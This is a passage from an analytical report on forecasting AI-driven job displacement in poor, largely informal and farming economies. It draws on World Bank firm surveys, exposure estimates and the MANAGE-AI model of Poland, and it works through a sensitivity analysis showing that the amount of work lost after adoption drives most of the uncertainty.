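This growth mostly reflects people moving out of farming and into services, as they usually do when countries get richer. The data run from 2012 to 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so nearly all of the growth came before employers could use it. The growth is therefore little evidence that AI creates jobs in the industries it affects most.

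A poor country could lose growth if AI slowed that movement. In Kenya, highly exposed services such as finance and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

### Workers missing from the evidence

For its 2026 report, the Bank surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. It asked about chatbots and about more advanced uses, such as AI agents that carry out tasks on their own and AI that automates a whole workflow.

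| Firms | Chatbots, six developing countries | Chatbots, United States | Agents or automation, six developing countries | Agents or automation, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
| All | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

About five in six small firms in the six developing countries had not recently used a chatbot, although the Bank describes AI use among small firms as "already pervasive". The gap with the United States is widest among larger firms, where American companies were three times as likely to use agents or automated workflows, the uses most likely to replace office staff.

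The survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services. It leaves out farms, unregistered businesses and people who work alone, so it excludes or barely reaches most workers in poorer countries. The published figures show how many firms use AI, but not how many employ fewer people because of it.

Job adverts have a similar gap. If AI pushed more people into market selling or sewing at home, online adverts would not record it.

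Chatbot data may include informal workers, but researchers can't identify them. A conversation about pricing looks much the same whether the seller has a registered shop or sells by the roadside. Website traffic data also leaves out informal workers who reach a language model through WhatsApp or a phone call. The Kenyan business owners who got advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp would not have appeared in the Bank's count of ChatGPT users.

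## What would a defensible forecast require?

To turn an exposure estimate into a forecast, researchers have to say how many people a technology will displace, which people, and by when. They have produced parts of such a forecast, mostly for rich countries. A defensible one for a country where most people farm or work for themselves needs seven things:

1. a named technology and a date
2. a stated population and definition of employment
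3. task data from rural and informal workers
4. an adoption path that includes costs
5. a model in which people move between formal, informal and farm work
6. results for earnings and hours as well as jobs
7. ranges, and a test on past data

### The technology, the date and the population

A defensible forecast needs to name a technology and a date, because otherwise almost no outcome could contradict it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) name both in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked experienced workers to judge how well 41 language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, they expect success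 rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task.

The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it halved every two and a half years, a failure rate of 30% would fall to about 7.5% after five years. Mertens and his co-authors treat their projection as an upper bound because progress could slow. Anyone can repeat the test in 2030 to check the projection.

The projection covers little of the work in a farming country because the researchers left out purely physical tasks. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs had the highest average success rate, 69%, but only because the test covered the written parts of those jobs and not the repairs.

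Forecasters also have to state whom their forecast covers, since a country's exposure can change when its statisticians stop counting subsistence farmers as employed. Gmyrek and colleagues come closest, listing the country, year, sample size and level of occupational detail for each of their 49 surveys, which date from 2013 to 2023. However, the list doesn't show which surveys count subsistence farmers as employed.

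Their main exposure estimates cover countries with 89% of sub-Saharan Africa's employment, but their internet-access estimates cover countries with only 21%. A forecaster who combines the two sets of results is therefore mixing different groups of countries. The scripts in the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* let other researchers check how the Bank produced its own figures.

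### Tasks and adoption

The international skills surveys leave out villages and farmers, so a forecaster needs new task data. Hurulle and Ekanayake would ideally like national statistical offices to collect it regularly. Because that is slow and expensive, they propose starting with small studies of selected industries or occupations. Researchers would record what people do, then compare it with O*NET's descriptions, task lists generated by language models and the skills named in job adverts. The results would show where the international descriptions are good enough.

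*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* reports a survey of 52 freelancers in Kenya between January and July 2024, and interviews with 20 of them. The researchers chose participants deliberately and through referrals, so the answers can't give a reliable average for Kenyan freelancers. Even a random sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Online freelancers are also among the easiest workers to reach. A similar study of maize farmers would need visits at planting, at harvest and in the dry season, because their work changes with the seasons.

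Task data show what AI could do, but a forecast also needs to estimate how fast people will adopt it. The World Bank modelled two adoption paths, starting from the share of people who used ChatGPT in 2025.

| Path | Use in low- and middle-income countries, 2055 | Use in high-income countries, 2055 | Low- and middle-income countries' use in 2035, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 95% | More than 10 times |
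| Gap-closing | 95% | 95% | Nearly 20 times |

The multiples are large because the starting point is low. The gap-closing path is a straight line, so it would reach about 33% in 2035. That is a rise of nearly 20 times, which implies that just under 2% of people used ChatGPT at the start.

These paths describe how many people use a chatbot for any purpose, not how many jobs involve AI. The Bank also assumed the 2055 levels instead of deriving them from costs. A better path would apply the break-even rule to each kind of job every year, as wages, AI prices and internet access change. The speed at which earlier technologies spread could help set the speed of this path, and one of the World Bank's background papers draws on the adoption of other digital technologies for lessons about AI in developing countries.

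### Where displaced workers go

The most ambitious attempt to model what happens after adoption is MANAGE-AI, which the World Bank developed with the ILO and first applied to Poland in June 2026. It is a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand. It solves for one year at a time, using each year's results as inputs to the next.

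MANAGE-AI divides what firms use into "hardware", which is physical labour and capital, and "software", which is human thinking and AI. AI can replace thinking work, while better software makes hardware more productive. A bank might therefore need fewer clerks, while a country investing in new data centres and power lines needs more builders. In the model, the ILO's exposure scores determine how strongly AI affects each occupation.

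According to the World Bank's *AI Could Boost Poland's Economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026), AI could raise Poland's GDP by 1.3% to 12.1% by 2035, depending on how fast firms invest, how quickly workers adapt and what the government does. Only about 8% of Polish firms use AI now.

According to TVP World's news report on the findings, *World Bank*, Poland would have 3,000 fewer jobs in 2035 than it would otherwise have had if people can move easily between sectors, and 341,000 fewer if they can't. Even with easy movement, employment in finance and insurance falls 24.8% below the baseline, while construction employment grows. An exposure index could identify the finance jobs, but it could not show whether the people who lost them would find other work.

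The model would need major changes before it could describe Ethiopia or Mali. It separates physical from cognitive labour, but a model of a poor country also has to separate employees, own-account workers and farm households. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model movement between formal and informal work, but in their model both kinds of work pay the same and farming is not a separate sector. The World Bank's standard model may be a good place to start. Beyene, Britz and colleagues describe it in *The MANAGE-WB Applied General Equilibrium Model of the World Bank* as a single-country model with several sectors and types of labour and capital. More than 50 countries use it, according to Gmyrek's *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*. A paper documenting the AI version was still in preparation when the Polish results came out.

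### Earnings, ranges and tests

In Poland, employment falls when people can't move between sectors. In a country without unemployment insurance, they are more likely to start selling in the street or return to a family farm. Suppose 100 clerks who earn $200 a month lose their jobs. Sixty become street sellers and earn $80 each, and 40 go back to farming and add $30 each to their families' income. Everyone is still employed, but their total earnings have fallen from $20,000 to $6,000 a month, and the existing street sellers have 60 new competitors. A forecast of jobs alone would miss both changes. The field experiments in Kenya and Karnataka measured profits, income or days of work, but only for people who got access to an AI assistant or a tractor, and for their neighbours.

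Forecasts also need ranges, because small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result. Kose and Stamm (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, find that different assumptions explain much of the wide spread in estimates of AI's effect on growth. In three published scenarios for advanced economies, AI would raise average annual growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to between 1.3% and 3.6%. Kose and Stamm add that few studies cover developing economies.

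A range can still be wrong, so forecasters should test their method on past data. They could take a survey from 2012, forecast clerical employment and farm earnings in 2022, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The method should at least beat a simple forecast that existing trends will continue. If a forecaster says nine in ten outcomes will fall within her ranges, about nine in ten should.

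Language models can't be tested fairly this way, because their training text describes what happened after 2012. The Global Automation Atlas came closest to a proper test, but it predicted differences between countries rather than changes over time.

### A worked forecast

A simple forecast can show which of these gaps matters most. It estimates how much work generative AI, without robots, will have displaced by 2035 in an imaginary low-income country. The country has 10 million workers, most of them farmers or self-employed, and subsistence farmers count as employed. The forecast measures lost work in full-job equivalents, so two stallholders who each lose half their income count as one displaced worker.

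Displacement is again exposure times adoption times loss, $D = E \times a \times d$, but $d$ is now the share of work lost in the jobs where somebody adopts AI.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, $E$ | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Adoption by 2035, $a$ | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Work lost after adoption, $d$ | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| **Workers displaced, $D$** | **0.01%** | **0.39%** | **4.1%** |
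| **Number out of 10 million** | **1,000** | **39,000** | **412,500** |

The exposure values come from Gmyrek and colleagues' figures for Ethiopia and for low-income countries on average, and from a World Bank scenario for 2035. The low adoption value is the share of exposed workers in Mali who have internet access. The middle value is the share of formal firms in six developing countries that already use a chatbot, and the high value comes from the World Bank's gap-closing path.

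There is much less evidence on lost work. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1% in Denmark and a 13% fall in hiring of young staff at American companies that adopted AI. On online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. None of these figures covers market stalls or small farms, and hiring can fall without employment falling.

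To find out which input matters most, each one can vary while the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input that varies | Displacement at its low value | Displacement at its high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.26% | 0.65% | 2.5 |
| Adoption | 0.20% | 0.64% | 3.3 |
| Work lost after adoption | 0.03% | 1.5% | 50 |

The amount of work lost after adoption matters far more than the other two. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add:

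$$\log D = \log E + \log a + \log d$$

If the inputs vary independently, the squares of their ranges on this scale add up to the square of the overall range. Work lost after adoption then accounts for 87% of the uncertainty, adoption for 8% and exposure for 5%. The same calculation narrows the overall range from about 400-fold to about 70-fold, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest.

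Exposure accounts for a small share partly because the forecast fixes the technology, the population and the definition of an exposed job. When those varied, exposure estimates for one hypothetical workforce ranged from 3% to 82%.

The World Bank concluded that adoption will matter most, but it compared adoption only with exposure and left out the work lost afterwards. Its adoption paths also start much lower. If the low value for adoption here were 2% instead of 10%, adoption would account for about a third of the uncertainty and work lost for nearly two-thirds.

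Using one average for all exposed jobs can also bias the forecast. Suppose office jobs are 3% of the workforce, 70% of them adopt AI, and 30% of the work in those jobs disappears. Another 12% of workers have exposed jobs such as driving or selling, with 10% adoption and 1% of work lost. Calculating the two groups separately gives a displacement rate of 0.64%. Multiplying the averages for all exposed jobs gives only 0.22%, because adoption and job loss are both concentrated in office jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues' internet data suggest that this concentration is real, since in low-income countries most graduates whose jobs are at risk of automation are online.

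The forecast counts only direct losses. It leaves out people who earn more because of AI, families who receive less money from abroad, and stallholders who lose customers to displaced clerks.

### If AI spreads to manual work

The World Bank also modelled what would happen to exposure by 2035 if AI could do more kinds of work. It ranked occupations by their generative AI scores and assumed that a fixed share $r$ of the unexposed occupations would become exposed each year. If a share $e$ is exposed today, the share after ten years is

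$$1 - (1 - e)(1 - r)^{10}$$

| Scenario | Newly exposed each year, $r$ | Exposed employment in low- and middle-income countries, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI | 2.5% | 25% |
| Moderate AI, with more office jobs | 2.5% | just above 30% |
| Advanced AI, including physical work | 10% | more than 50% |

In the advanced scenario, 75% of occupations are exposed by 2035, which implies that about 28% are exposed now. In the moderate scenario, about 44% of occupations would be exposed but only 25% of employment, because many people in poorer countries work in the occupations with the lowest scores. The Bank says rapid technical progress would raise exposure fourfold, but a rise from its current figure of about 21% to just over 50% is an increase of about two and a half times.

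The advanced scenario reasonably illustrates how far exposure could spread, but it is a poor guide to which manual workers would be affected first. Crop labourers would be among the last to become exposed in the scenario because they have the lowest generative AI score, although a breakthrough in farm robots could expose them much earlier.

In the worked forecast, raising exposure from 15% to 50% adds manual jobs equal to 35% of the workforce. These jobs need a separate estimate of the adoption rate, because robots cost more than chatbots. The Global Automation Atlas gives low estimates for robots, and automatic sewing equipment is scarce in Asian garment factories. Both suggest slow adoption in poor countries.

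In the tractor experiment in Karnataka, hired women worked about 12% fewer days per acre on farms offered cheaper machines, which gives a rough value for the work lost. The additional displacement depends on how widely farms adopt the machines.

| Manual jobs in which somebody adopts robots by 2035 | Additional displacement | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 1.23% |
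| 40% | 1.68% | 2.07% |

If robots spread as quickly as chatbots do in the middle forecast, total displacement would roughly triple. At 1% adoption, it would hardly change, even though more than three times as many jobs would be exposed. Current costs make the first row more likely than the others. But renting could speed adoption by sparing farmers the cost of buying machines, and cheaper rentals quickly raised tractor use in Karnataka.

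### Should governments forecast or monitor?

A government might reasonably decide that a forecast with a 70-fold range isn't worth paying for. According to the United Nations' description of a session on the World Bank model, economic projections for AI still run from modest gains to transformative growth. Firms are uncertain too. In the Bank's survey, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their output over three years by 2% if it developed slowly and 21% if it developed rapidly. The most important effects may also come from inventions nobody has thought of yet. Few people studying how early computers affected bank tellers would have predicted smartphone banking.

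Detailed models also take a lot of work. Gmyrek and the Bank's teams spent a year and a half adapting an existing model for Poland, which has much better data than most poor countries. Officials may also trust a single precise number from such a model more than they should.

Gmyrek writes that the discussion at the Polish launch suggested the challenge had shifted from measuring exposure to deciding how to respond. That may be right for Poland, but it is less convincing for countries where nobody has recorded what most workers do.

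Governments could instead track what happens. The Bank's survey of more than 4,200 firms is a useful template, because it asks about specific uses of AI and the Bank publishes the responses. It covers only formal firms with at least five workers, so governments would need a household version. Interviewers could return to the same people each year and ask about their earnings and hours in every job, whether they use AI, and whether they have lost customers. Adding these questions to an existing labour survey would probably cost less than building a new economic model. It would also provide evidence on how much work is lost after adoption, which causes most of the uncertainty in the worked forecast.

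Monitoring can miss small changes in employment. Rwanda's survey in Gmyrek and colleagues' data has about 19,000 observations. With a sample that size, a change of less than about one percentage point in the share of people in work could be due to chance, so the survey would not detect a change as small as the middle forecast of 0.39%. Interviewing more clerks, drivers and shopkeepers would help, and an exposure index is a good way to choose which occupations to include.

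A survey also can't count clerical jobs that never appear. To detect those, researchers must estimate how many clerks the country would have had without AI, which is a kind of forecast. Some decisions also can't wait for survey results. A college that opens an accounting course today won't produce graduates for several years.

For most poor countries, it makes sense to start with monitoring and a simple forecast with wide ranges, then build a detailed model once there is local evidence to put into it. Mertens and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They found that AI improved gradually across many kinds of task, so a yearly survey has a chance of catching the effects as they develop. Adoption could still speed up suddenly if prices fell or internet access improved.

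### Questions to ask of a published figure

The same requirements can help readers judge how much an estimate in the news can support. For example, TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026) describes 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries as under threat.

| Question | Answer for the 4.5% |
|---|---|
| Which technology, and by when? | Generative AI as rated in 2025, with no date for any job losses |
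| Who counts as employed? | It depends on each country's survey |
| Whose tasks did researchers score? | Tasks from a Polish list of occupations |
| Is it an average score or a count of jobs? | A count of jobs in the two most exposed categories |
| Does it include costs and adoption? | No |
| Does it follow people into other work? | No |
| Does it measure lost jobs, hours or earnings? | None of these; it measures what AI could do |
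| Does it have a range, and has anyone tested it on past data? | The headline figure has no range, and it makes no dated prediction to test |

"Under threat" is therefore too strong. A reader comparing the 4.5% with another figure should first check which technology and population each covers, and whether each is an average or a count. If those differ, the gap between the figures may have nothing to do with how many people will lose work.
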